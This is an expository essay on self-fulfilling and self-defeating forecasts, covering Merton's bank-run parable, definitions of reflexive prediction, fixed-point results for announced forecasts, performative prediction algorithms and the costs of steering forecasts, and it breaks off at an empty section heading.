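# Acting on predictions that change their own outcome: following the forecast or comparing with no action

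## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-influencing forecast is one whose announcement or use changes the probability of the event it describes. For example, if an economist predicts a glut of wheat, growers who believe the prediction may plant something else and prevent the glut. Forecasts of elections, traffic, bank failures and epidemics can also influence their outcomes, since people hear them in time to react. A forecast is self-fulfilling if the reaction moves events toward the forecast outcome and self-defeating if it moves them away. The usual term in machine learning is "performative", which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses for any causal influence that a prediction has on its target.

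Philosophers of science have mostly asked whether forecasts that change their own outcomes can still test a theory. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, focus instead on the person who receives the forecast and can change the outcome. She can take the forecast as given and respond to it, or she can ask what would happen if she did nothing and compare her other options with that. The two procedures can recommend different acts, and the choice between them depends largely on exactly what the forecaster was predicting.

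The worry that forecasts can change their own outcomes is older than the terms now used for it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, find it in the work of the logician John Venn, who remarked in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may alter that conduct. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative and widely read economic forecast would prompt activity that made it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner start from his pessimism and from three economists' reply in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can, under certain conditions, announce a figure that still comes true.

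### Bank runs and crime maps

The sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and explained it with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, and much of its resources are liquid. A rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumor to form a queue, the queue frightens others, and within two days the bank has failed. Each depositor acts sensibly given what he believes. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts behavior which makes it true. He named its opposite the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote.

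A forecast can change its own outcome in natural science as well as in human affairs, provided there is an agent who can influence that outcome. Merton thought the effect was peculiar to human affairs, noting that astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not change its orbit. He was right about comets, but Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, gives a counterexample from physics. A physicist correctly calculates that, given existing technology, an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who reads the prediction invents a way to stop it. The prediction fails because the engineer believed it.

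Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself can depend on which quantity it predicts, as well as on how people react. Since 2011 many American cities have adopted software that predicts where and when crime will be high. King and Mertens describe a case in which a police captain sends extra patrols to a predicted hotspot. Suppose the department measures crime by arrests and police reports. The extra officers record more of the crime that was already happening, so the measured rate is high, as predicted, even though nobody living there has changed what they do. Now suppose that someone measures crime independently of the patrols, and that the patrols deter people or drive them elsewhere. The rate then falls, and the prediction defeats itself.

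The self-fulfilling version comes from what King and Mertens call a process mistake, which is treating as fixed some feature of the world that one's own actions influence. The captain takes the crime figure for a fact about the neighborhood when it partly depends on his roster. Because the prediction came true, he sees no sign of the error. Merton also noticed that, after the crash, whoever spread the rumor can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right from the start.

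Later writers have dropped the requirement in Merton's definition that the belief be false at the outset. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, objects that sometimes there is no clear fact for the belief to be false about. If police who expect violence attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say what would settle whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. One can still ask whether it would have dispersed quietly if the police had held back. Biggs therefore replaces the falsity requirement with a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. He adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is going on and think the belief merely tracked reality. That condition suits social pathologies, which were Merton's subject, but it is too strict for decision theory, where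 the interesting agent often knows that she is influencing the outcome.

### What philosophers count as a reflexive prediction

Philosophers of science took up Merton's idea under the name "reflexive prediction". Roger Buck's 1963 account, as Harel sets it out, has four conditions. First, the prediction's truth-value would have been different if its publicity had been different (if, say, a published prediction had stayed private). Second, its actual degree of publicity was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that led them to act. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it. Fourth, something about its publication or the consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected. This last condition relies on a tacit contrast between normal and disturbed conditions, and Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*,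 thought Buck was right to rely on it. The contrast makes the ordinary course of events the baseline for judging what the prediction changed.

In 1973 George Romanos reduced the definition of a reflexive prediction to one requirement, that the way someone formulates and disseminates the prediction must help cause it to come out true or false. Harel finds this too broad. A scholar might predict how many articles the open journals in his field will carry, then publish the prediction in one of those journals as the one article needed to reach that number. The prediction would count as reflexive under Romanos's definition even though nobody had believed it or reacted to it.

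*A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) raises the opposite problem, that the definition is too strict. Kopec reads Romanos as requiring that publication alone settle a prediction's truth-value, and almost nothing in social life meets that standard. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. If an analyst makes no prediction, Jones wins only if all ten coins fall his way, so Smith's chance is above 99.9 percent. If she predicts on television that Jones will win, eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for him, and his chance rises above 99.9 percent. The prediction reverses the odds without guaranteeing either result. Kopec therefore calls a prediction *strongly* reflexive if publishing it is enough to switch its truth-value, and *weakly* reflexive if publishing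 it is enough to change the probability of the predicted event. Weak reflexivity includes strong reflexivity and comes in degrees. It is also the notion a decision-maker can use, since she weighs probabilities.

Kopec's measure still fits numerical forecasts badly. In *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, Lowe (2018) considers the hypothesis that people contribute nothing to a public good when they can ride free on others. In experiments that two psychologists reported in 1981, most groups gave between 40 and 60 percent of their resources, while graduate students of economics gave about 20 percent. It is disputed whether economics taught the students to be selfish or attracted selfish students. If it taught them, the theory has moved behavior a long way toward its own prediction, yet the probability that everyone gives exactly nothing has hardly changed, so the effect is tiny by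 Kopec's measure. Kopec also notes that saying X has a 90 percent chance of winning is different from predicting that X will win, and that announcing the 90 percent figure may move the true chance closer to 90 percent or further from it. For such forecasts, the relevant quantity is the distance between the announced number and the resulting probability.

Harel wants a definition that scientists can check against data. He compares what a theory predicts about the same variable at two times. A theory is self-defeating if its earlier prediction was true and its later one false, the people concerned believed the later one, that belief explains their reaction, and the reaction was causally sufficient to make the prediction false. For example, a theory of wheat prices would qualify if it predicted correctly until growers believed its forecast and their reaction made the forecast false. The advantage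 of this definition is that anyone can look up the two predictions and the two prices, whereas nobody can observe what the price would have been if the growers had not known the forecast. But the last condition still requires a judgment that the growers' reaction moved the price, rather than something else such as a drought, and it is not obvious how to make that judgment without asking what the growers would otherwise have done. Someone who has yet to choose has to consider counterfactuals anyway, because she will carry out at most one of her options.

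### An outbreak, and what would happen anyway

Consider a health officer who faces an outbreak of disease. If it becomes severe it costs 100, in some unit that combines illness, deaths and money. If she does nothing, the probability of a severe outbreak is 0.8. She can impose restrictions, which cost 20 and bring the probability down to 0.2. Her expected losses are:

- doing nothing: 0.8 × 100 = 80
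- restrictions: 0.2 × 100 + 20 = 40

She should impose the restrictions. This choice is straightforward because she has a probability for each act. Suppose instead that she lacks these figures and asks a team of forecasters for a single number, the probability that the outbreak will be severe. She wants to know what would happen anyway, but the team could honestly answer 0.8, 0.2 or 0.5, depending on what it takes "anyway" to mean.

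The *no-action forecast*, here 0.8, is the probability of a severe outbreak if something made the officer do nothing. If she has never left an outbreak alone, nobody has observed how often outbreaks become severe when she does nothing.

The *as-usual forecast* is the probability if past practice continues, including whatever officers usually do. If they have always imposed restrictions, it is 0.2, which a statistician would get from the records. An official might misread this as a fact about the disease and conclude that restrictions are hardly worth the trouble, forgetting that the restrictions produced the 0.2. Merton describes the same mistake in the main application of his idea, to racial discrimination. White unionists in the United States observed that Black workers broke strikes, and took this as grounds for keeping them out of the unions. But they had observed how Black workers acted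 while they were excluded. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and barred from unions took the jobs that strikebound employers offered. Merton reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had let Black workers in.

The *unread forecast* is the probability of the event if nobody sees the forecast and people act as they would without it. Suppose that without a forecast the officer goes by other signs and, as far as the team can tell, is equally likely to restrict or to do nothing. The unread forecast is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The economists of 1954 meant something close to this by "private" predictions, which have no causal powers because they are not made public. Kopec's baseline, the chance of the event if nobody disseminates the prediction, is the same idea.

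These numbers are easy to confuse because they are sometimes equal. If an officer never acts without a warning, the unread forecast is 0.8, the same as the no-action forecast. If the officer always restricts, it is 0.2, the same as the as-usual forecast. For an officer between these extremes, the unread forecast differs from both. Suppose the team announces 0.8 and the alarmed officer imposes restrictions, so the probability of a severe outbreak is now 0.2. The announcement lowered the probability by 0.3, measured from the unread forecast. The restrictions lowered it by 0.6, measured from the no-action forecast. Someone deciding whether to pay for forecasts needs the first figure, and someone deciding whether to restrict needs the second.

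The example also shows why the direction of self-influence depends on the number announced. Announcing 0.8 is self-defeating if it leads to restrictions, since the true probability is then 0.2. Announcing 0.2 is also self-defeating if it reassures the officer into doing nothing, because a severe outbreak then becomes more likely and the forecast less accurate.

### Two ways to use a forecast

In *forecast-following*, the officer takes the announced probability as given and chooses the act that looks best at that probability, without considering how her act would change it. People rightly use weather forecasts this way, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain. For the letter in the outbreak, with an announced probability *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* for doing nothing and 100*p* + 20 for restrictions, so restrictions appear only to add 20 to the loss. More often, people follow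 a forecast by using a rule of thumb, such as imposing restrictions whenever the probability is above one half, which also ignores how restrictions change the probability.

In *comparison with no action*, the officer starts from the no-action forecast of 0.8, which carries a loss of 80, and values each act by how much it reduces that loss. Restrictions reduce it to 40, counting the loss from the restrictions themselves, so they are worth 40. Forecasters must therefore give her an *option-by-option forecast* instead of a single number, with one probability for each thing she could do, including nothing.

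The procedures differ partly in the kind of probability they use. The probability of a severe outbreak *conditional on* restrictions, written P(severe | restrictions), is the probability one should assign on learning that the officer has imposed them. It also reflects whatever led her to impose them. If officers restrict mainly when a dangerous strain is already spreading, this probability can be high even though the restrictions help.

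The probability of a severe outbreak *under an intervention*, written P(severe | do(restrictions)), is the probability that the outbreak would be severe if something unconnected with its state set her choice to restrictions and everything else followed as it normally would. The 0.8 and 0.2 in the example are both probabilities under an intervention, so the difference between them is the effect of the act.

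Two established theories of rational choice differ in the same way. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, so it uses probabilities under an intervention. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it uses probabilities conditional on the act. The two theories agree in the health officer's case as long as restrictions are not evidence of a worse outbreak, given everything she knows. They can recommend different acts when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor acts on a forecast of the choice before the chooser makes it.

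## When an announced forecast can come true

If a high forecast makes the health officer impose restrictions and a low one reassures her, her forecasters seem bound to be wrong. Morgenstern thought everyone who publishes an economic forecast is in the same position.

*Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of the first American economic forecasters, describes the book that Morgenstern wrote during a stay at Harvard. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for the regular patterns that the Harvard Economic Service looked for in it. He also saw a problem in people's reactions to forecasts, which he compared to the struggle between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who each try to guess what the other will do. He added that the endless chain of guesses and counter-guesses gets worse with more than two people.

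### A forecast that survives its own announcement

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, looked for a forecast of a commodity's price that would still be correct after people had reacted to it. In the same year, Herbert Simon did the same for election forecasts, which may lead voters to switch to the expected winner or to the underdog.

Suppose wheat growers plant more when they expect a higher price, so that if they all expect *P* dollars a bushel, the price at harvest will be 12 − *P*/2. If an economist whom they all believe announces a price of 10, the price will be 7. If she announces 6, it will be 9. But if she announces 8, the growers will plant just enough to make the price 8. The rule 12 − *P*/2 is a *response function*, which gives the result of each possible forecast. When the forecast is the probability of an event, the response function gives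 the event's true probability once the forecast has been announced. A forecast that equals its own result, like the price of 8, is a *fixed point*.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point exists whenever the response function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and the outcome stays within bounds. Suppose the forecast *F* and the result *R*(*F*) are single numbers between 0 and 1. The gap *R*(*F*) − *F* cannot be negative at *F* = 0, because *R*(0) is at least 0, and it cannot be positive at *F* = 1, because *R*(1) is at most 1. If *R* has no jumps, neither does the gap, so it must be zero for some *F* from 0 to 1, and there *R*(*F*) = *F*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left side of a square to the right side, which must touch the diagonal, where the result equals the forecast, if the line is unbroken.

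The interval has to be closed, meaning it includes its endpoints. If the response function is (1 + *F*)/2, the only fixed point is 1, and a forecaster who refused to announce certainties would never announce it.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several forecasts at once. Suppose the economist announces prices for wheat, corn and barley, and each harvest price depends on all three announcements. Each gap between announced and harvest price may be zero for some set of announcements without all three being zero for the same set. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible lists of three bounded prices form such a set, so if the harvest prices stay within the same bounds and vary continuously with the announcements,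 at least one list is correct for all three crops. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a list or show how many there are.

Simon's case assumes that the vote share varies continuously with the forecast. Because voters come in whole numbers, the share actually moves in small steps and may skip the exact fixed point, where the result equals the forecast. In a large electorate the resulting error is tiny, as long as no small change in the forecast sways many voters at once.

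A more serious difficulty is that the forecaster has to know the response function. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the wheat growers trust the economist only halfway, and expect a price midway between her forecast *P* and last year's price of 4. The harvest price is then 11 − *P*/4, so the correct forecast is 8.80. If she announces 8, thinking they believe her completely, the price will be 9. Each degree of belief has a different correct forecast, and Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never find the right one even though it exists.

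Jordan narrowed the result in another way in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), which studied a whole economy of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still held, in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative "conceptually". This refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility in principle, but it gives a working forecaster little help.

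### When the officer reacts to the number

Go back to the health officer, and suppose she restricts only when the forecast exceeds 0.5. The probability of a severe outbreak is then 0.8 after any forecast up to 0.5, and 0.2 after any forecast above it. To be correct, a forecast would have to be 0.8 or 0.2. But 0.8 is above the threshold and produces 0.2, while 0.2 is below it and produces 0.8. No forecast is correct. The 1954 argument does not apply, because the response function jumps from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. (A choice can be unstable in the same way, if deciding on an act is itself a reason to prefer a different one.)

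Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a more extreme example. Policy-makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. Distancing is certain to prevent the cases, and without it they are certain to come, so no single forecast can be correct. They argue for giving a separate forecast for each option instead. For the health officer, the pair "0.8 if you do nothing, 0.2 if you restrict" is correct whatever she does, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through her decision. If the announcement also frightens the public into staying at home, the pair can be wrong too.

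Officers may also react more gradually. Suppose the probability that this one restricts is equal to the forecast *F*. The probability of a severe outbreak is then

0.2*F* + 0.8(1 − *F*) = 0.8 − 0.6*F*.

Setting this equal to *F* gives 1.6*F* = 0.8, so the only correct forecast is 0.5. After that forecast, she restricts half the time, with an expected loss of 40, and does nothing half the time, with an expected loss of 80, so her average loss is 60. In general, her expected loss after a forecast of *F* is 80 − 40*F*. It is lowest when the forecasters announce that a severe outbreak is certain, because she then always restricts and her expected loss is 40, which is 20 less than after the correct forecast. But the announcement of certainty is off by 0.8, the largest error possible here.

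Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, find the same problem in a medical example based on a study from Pittsburgh. A statistical model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, because hospitals had been admitting them directly to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors relied on this prediction and sent these patients home, more of them would die and the prediction would be wrong. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would raise the predicted risk to allow for the doctors' reaction. But if he raised it too far, the doctors would treat the patients intensively, the patients would recover, and he would be wrong again. Only an intermediate prediction comes true, because it leaves the doctors unsure how to treat the patients, whose outcomes are then intermediate too. Zezulka and Genin conclude that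 aiming only at accuracy is itself a questionable moral commitment, since it accepts worse outcomes than the doctors could achieve.

### Accuracy without knowing the response function

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) answers the objection that forecasters do not know how people will respond. He gives a method that learns accurate forecasts from experience, even when the response function jumps. Such jumps are common in practice. School counselors, for instance, often decide which students get extra attention based on whether a predicted probability is below a fixed threshold.

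The method relies on a weaker notion of correctness. For each case the forecaster sees some features *x*, such as a patient's age and smoking history, and announces a forecast *p*. The outcome *y* then depends on *x* and *p* in any way at all. A *test* is a function *c*(*x*, *p*) that gives more weight to some errors than to others. The forecasts pass a list of tests, with tolerance ε, if for every test on the list

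|E[*c*(*x*, *p*)(*y* − *p*)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over cases. If the only test is the constant 1, the average forecast has to match the average outcome, which is how Perdomo reads the requirement of 1954. A test that equals 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else demands the same match among smokers. Other tests can depend on the forecast itself, to check, for example, that events given a probability near 0.7 happen about 70 percent of the time.

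How much it means to pass the tests depends on which tests are on the list. With the officer who restricts above 0.5, forecasters could pass the constant test by announcing 0 on half of all occasions and 1 on the other half. Severe outbreaks would follow with probability 0.8 after a forecast of 0 and 0.2 after a forecast of 1. Every forecast would be off by 0.8, but the forecasters would pass because the average forecast and the average outcome would both be 0.5.

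Perdomo's method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent. In every round, the forecaster commits to a rule for turning features into forecasts, and the opponent, who can see the rule, picks the next case and its outcome. Existing algorithms for this game ensure that, whatever the opponent does, the total error on each test grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error shrinks toward zero. The same guarantee covers a public that reacts to forecasts, because its reactions can't cause more error than a deliberate opponent could. The method therefore runs such an algorithm on *n* real cases, keeps the *n* rules it produces, and picks one of them at random for each new case. With high probability, the error on every test shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, which is the best possible rate even for events that do not react to forecasts.

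One such algorithm, K29, adds up its past errors for each forecast it could announce, giving more weight to past occasions with similar features and a similar forecast. The sum is positive if similar forecasts have been too low and negative if they have been too high. The algorithm announces a number at which the sum is zero. If no such number exists, it announces 0 or 1. With the threshold officer, forecasts below 0.5 turn out too low and forecasts above it too high, so under a demanding list of tests the announcements cluster around 0.5. Sometimes the forecast is just below 0.5 and she does nothing, and sometimes it is just above and she restricts.

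Anyone who sorted the records finely enough would see that severe outbreaks follow forecasts of 0.499 in 80 percent of cases and forecasts of 0.501 in 20 percent. The guarantee for K29 does not rule out this mismatch, because it covers only tests that change continuously with the forecast, and such tests barely change between 0.499 and 0.501. The officer's average loss is again 60.

The method assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that forecasts change outcomes but not the features of the cases. The response to a given forecast must also stay the same from one round to the next. The forecaster needs many rounds, so someone who has to forecast a single epidemic can learn little this way.

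Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass every continuous test and still have the largest possible average squared error. In his example, an event has probability *p* + 0.01 after any forecast *p* up to 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 after any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who chooses at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a number slightly above it can pass the tests as closely as anyone likes. The event then happens about half the time, and because the forecast is always near 0.5, the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast in this example can have. A forecaster who always announces 0 makes the event happen 1 percent of the time and has an average squared error of 0.01.

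The forecasts near 0.5 look good only because they are judged on the outcomes they produced. No other forecast would have scored better on those outcomes. This property is called *performative stability*, and a forecaster also reaches it if she keeps refitting her model to the latest data and the process settles down. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when every forecast is judged on the outcomes it would itself have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to achieve a low error: learning how the world currently is, and *steering* it to a state where the error is smaller, as announcing 0 does in Perdomo's example.

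Optimality in this sense still depends only on the forecaster's error. In the same example, announcing 1 also gives a squared error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99 percent of the time. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but if the event is a death, their consequences are very different.

### A bank with three correct forecasts

Very different forecasts can each be exactly correct. Suppose depositors read a forecast *F* of the probability that their bank will fail. If the forecast is at most 0.3, they stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. As the forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.7, more of them withdraw their money and the probability of failure rises linearly to 0.9, where it stays for higher forecasts. The response function is 2*F* − 0.5 on the sloping part, which equals *F* at 0.5. On the flat parts it equals *F* at 0.1 and 0.9. A forecaster who announces any of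 these three fixed points will be right.

The three fixed points behave differently when the forecaster is slightly off. Suppose she replaces each forecast with the failure rate it produced. If she starts at 0.51, her forecasts go to 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82, then stay at 0.9. If she starts at 0.49, they go to 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.34, 0.18, then stay at 0.1. The middle fixed point *repels* nearby forecasts and the outer two *attract* them. A fixed point attracts if the response function is flatter there than the diagonal (a slope between −1 and 1) and repels if it is steeper. For the officer who restricts with probability *F*, the slope is −0.6, so the same corrections lead to 0.5 from either side. From 0.6, the forecasts go to 0.44, then 0.536, and so on, with a smaller error each time.

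A continuous response function that slopes downward everywhere crosses the diagonal exactly once. It can cross more than once only if it slopes upward somewhere, as it does when people copy what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera separates people into "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. People in a bank run are trackers, while drivers in a traffic jam are hermits because each wants the road that the others avoid. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast is possible, and the main obstacle is credibility.

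This undermines the conclusion Grunberg and Modigliani drew from their result, which Palacio-Vera reports as the claim that the major difficulties of social prediction reduce to those of private prediction. A forecaster could know everything about the bank and its depositors and still have to decide whether to announce 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. All three are correct, so accuracy does not settle the choice. Average squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecaster paid by that measure would have no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

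### Choosing among the fixed points

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the obvious choice is the one with the best consequences. *FixDT*, an online essay on a theory that Scott Garrabrant named "fixed-point decision theory", applies this rule to an agent's own beliefs. The essay is motivated by cases where something works only if one believes it will, such as the wall at the railway station in *Harry Potter*, which lets through only those who expect to pass.

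Ordinary decision theory starts from a probability for each event. Here that would settle the matter too early, since the agent would either happen to believe in the wall or not. In FixDT, an agent's "belief" is instead a map from each set of probabilities she might adopt to the probabilities that would be true if she adopted it. An ordinary belief, about something her opinions cannot affect, is a map that gives the same output for every input.

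The agent then settles on actual probabilities under two constraints. The *epistemic constraint* requires them to be a fixed point of her map, so that adopting them does not make them false. The *instrumental constraint* requires her to pick the fixed point with the highest expected utility. If the bank's forecaster followed this rule and wanted the bank to survive, the epistemic constraint would leave 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the instrumental constraint would select 0.1.

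*FixDT* requires the map to be continuous so that a fixed point is sure to exist. This seems to exclude some possible situations, such as a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below one half. The accurate map for that sentence jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and has no fixed point, as in the case of the officer with her threshold. The essay replies that the map represents what the agent believes about her own influence, and that her self-knowledge may be limited. She can approximate the jump with a very steep continuous line, which crosses the diagonal near one half. This reply is reasonable for an agent who is unsure exactly where her threshold lies, but it does not help the health officer's forecasters, who face a real jump.

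The rule could in principle cover all action. For example, a robot's motor might turn on whenever the robot assigns a high enough probability to the motor turning on. The predictions "on" and "off" are then both self-fulfilling, so the robot acts by choosing which to believe and needs no separate list of available actions. But unless its designers correctly specify from the start how the world responds to its probabilities, the robot has to learn which parts respond, and *FixDT* gives heuristic arguments, not a proof, for doubting that it can.

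The first reason is that the agent observes only what happens, not the probability that its forecast produced. Suppose it holds several candidate maps with different weights, adopts a fixed point of their weighted average, and afterwards gives more weight to the maps that were pushing the probability toward what actually happened. In the bank case, suppose one candidate is the true response function and the other moves every forecast halfway toward 0.9. The other map's only fixed point is 0.9, and once that map has more than 40 percent of the weight, 0.9 is also the only fixed point of the average. The agent then announces 0.9, and the bank fails nine times in ten. Both maps give a probability of 0.9 when the forecast is 0.9, so the true map gains no weight relative to the other, however many banks fail. The agent never announces 0.1, so it never finds out that 0.1 would also have been correct.

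Repelling fixed points are hard to learn even when the agent comes close to one. If it announces 0.52 in the bank case, the true probability of failure is 0.54. Because failures are slightly more common than forecast, the maps that push the forecast up gain weight, and the next forecast is likely to be even higher. Near an attracting fixed point, the same process helps the agent learn it. After a forecast of 0.2, the true probability is 0.1, so the maps that pull the forecast down toward 0.1 gain weight.

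An agent may therefore be able to learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. This does no harm at the bank, where nobody wants 0.5, but the best fixed point is not guaranteed to attract. *FixDT* describes a television network that reports expert predictions of bank runs. The network reports as accurately as it can, and when several reports would be accurate, it chooses the one that leads to the fewest runs. Here the fixed points with few runs repel. Each week there are about 5 percent more runs than the network forecast, so the reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the runs increase with them. The executives eventually tell the reporters to publish figures 10 percent below their honest estimates.

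### Forecasts chosen for their effects

The executives have given up the epistemic constraint and now choose forecasts only for their consequences. This is steering in a stronger sense than Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's, which still aimed for a small error. Zezulka and Genin call it "optimal steering" and trace it to Perdomo and others, who suggested that if predictions shape the world, one goal of prediction may be to move outcomes toward socially desirable targets.

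The case for steering is strongest when everyone agrees on what outcome would be good, the response to forecasts is known and stable, and people use the forecast for a single decision. The officer who restricts with probability *F* fits these conditions. Her loss is 60 on average if the forecasters announce the correct forecast of 0.5, and 40 if they announce 1. For the officer who restricts when the forecast is above 0.5, no forecast is correct, so the forecasters may as well announce 0.51 to get the restrictions. Zezulka and Genin admit that it seems rather cold-blooded to insist on accuracy when an inaccurate number would do so much good.

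Their main objection is that people notice when predictions are adjusted to influence them. In their invented example, caseworkers at employment offices in Graz, Austria, use predicted risks of long-term unemployment to allocate training places, and they reserve the best places for people at moderate risk. The modelers want to reduce the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work, so they label more of the city's unemployed women as moderate risks. At first the gap narrows. Then the caseworkers see that the scores have moved away from their historical levels and suspect that the modelers are understating the risks. They begin to reserve places for people labeled as low risk, who are more likely to be men, and the plan fails. The modelers had allowed for how caseworkers respond to a score, but their own policy changed that response. Similarly, the viewers in *FixDT* add back the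 network's 10 percent cut when they learn of it.

The health officer would have good reason to do the same. If her forecasters announce 1 before every outbreak, she can learn nothing from the number about any particular outbreak. Once she realizes this, she will go back to relying on other signs, which lead her to restrict about half the time. Her average loss will then return to 60, and the forecasters will no longer be able to warn her when an outbreak is unusually dangerous.

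How soon this happens depends on whether users can check the forecasts against events. An officer who is repeatedly told that a severe outbreak is certain, but sees one in only a fifth of cases, will soon notice that the forecasts are wrong. Depositors told that a bank has a 0.1 probability of failing will find no such error, because about one in ten such banks does fail. Choosing the best fixed point therefore influences people without giving them a reason to distrust the forecast, which is an advantage of keeping the epistemic constraint. This choice doesn't help the officer who restricts with probability *F*, because the only fixed point in that case is a bad one.

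Zezulka and Genin also object that steering takes the goal for granted. In their employment example, some policy-makers want to give the best training to the people at highest risk, while others think this wastes places on people who will not benefit. Both sides need to know what training would do for each group, and they cannot learn this from a score that modelers have adjusted to serve one side's goal. Zezulka and Genin would instead have modelers predict how each person would fare with and without training, so that people who disagree about the goal can use the same numbers.

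## Taking the forecast as given

A user can follow a forecast in two ways, which can lead to opposite acts. Under the *fixed-probability rule*, she uses the same announced probability to calculate the expected loss of every act, then picks the act with the lowest expected loss. Under the *threshold rule*, she takes a particular precaution whenever the probability exceeds a set level. The health officer would never impose restrictions under the fixed-probability rule but often would under the threshold rule.

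### Covering a market stall

The fixed-probability rule is right for most uses of weather forecasts. Suppose a market trader can cover her stall at a cost of 10. Rain would do 50 of damage to uncovered stock and 10 to covered stock, so the cover avoids a loss of 40. If the probability of rain is *p*, her expected losses are:

- no cover: 50*p*
- cover: 10 + 10*p*

She should cover the stall if 40*p* is more than 10, or *p* is above 0.25. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule, under which protection is worthwhile if the probability exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of protection and *L* is the loss it would avoid.

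Both lines use the same *p* because the cover doesn't affect the rain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on self-influencing predictions, lists weather among the subjects where such feedback is less common. But the trader still has to check what the forecaster is predicting. If an insurer gave her the probability that her stock will get wet, she couldn't use it in both lines, because the cover changes that probability.

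Restrictions work by lowering the probability of a severe outbreak, so an officer who treats that probability as fixed ignores the only good they do. A more accurate forecast would not help her, because restrictions would seem to do only harm whatever the probability was.

Doctors can make the same mistake with models that predict whether a patient will die. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a high predicted risk can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can then cause the death. Whether the team has reasoned badly depends on what treatment the patients behind the prediction received. If 95 percent of similar patients died despite full treatment, treatment probably offers little, but if many of them died after doctors had withdrawn treatment, the 95 percent death rate is much weaker evidence about what treatment could do.

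### The Idle Argument

This mistake is much older than statistics. In *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, Cicero reports an argument that Greek philosophers called the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. If you are fated to recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

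The argument is that whether the patient recovers or dies, he is better off without the doctor's fee. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning, the inference that an act is better overall because it is better in every state of the world. The officer who holds the probability fixed reasons the same way, with the burden of restrictions in place of the fee. But dominance reasoning works only if the state is independent of the act. Decision theorists disagree about whether this independence has to be causal or evidential, but recovery depends on calling a competent doctor in both senses.

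Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the late third century BC, believed that everything is fated, but he replied that some fated events depend on others. It may be fated that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. But it cannot be fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "co-fated", and held that calling the doctor may be fated along with the recovery.

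His reply shows that the words "whether or not" do not follow from the prediction. Likewise, if a forecast of 0.2 for the outbreak is correct only because the officer will restrict, it does not follow that the probability would be 0.2 without restrictions. But the patient cannot tell from the reply whether the doctor is worth the fee. People with colds nearly always recover, with or without a doctor. The patient needs to know his chance of recovery without the doctor, which he cannot get from a prediction that he will see the doctor and recover.

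### What a threshold assumes

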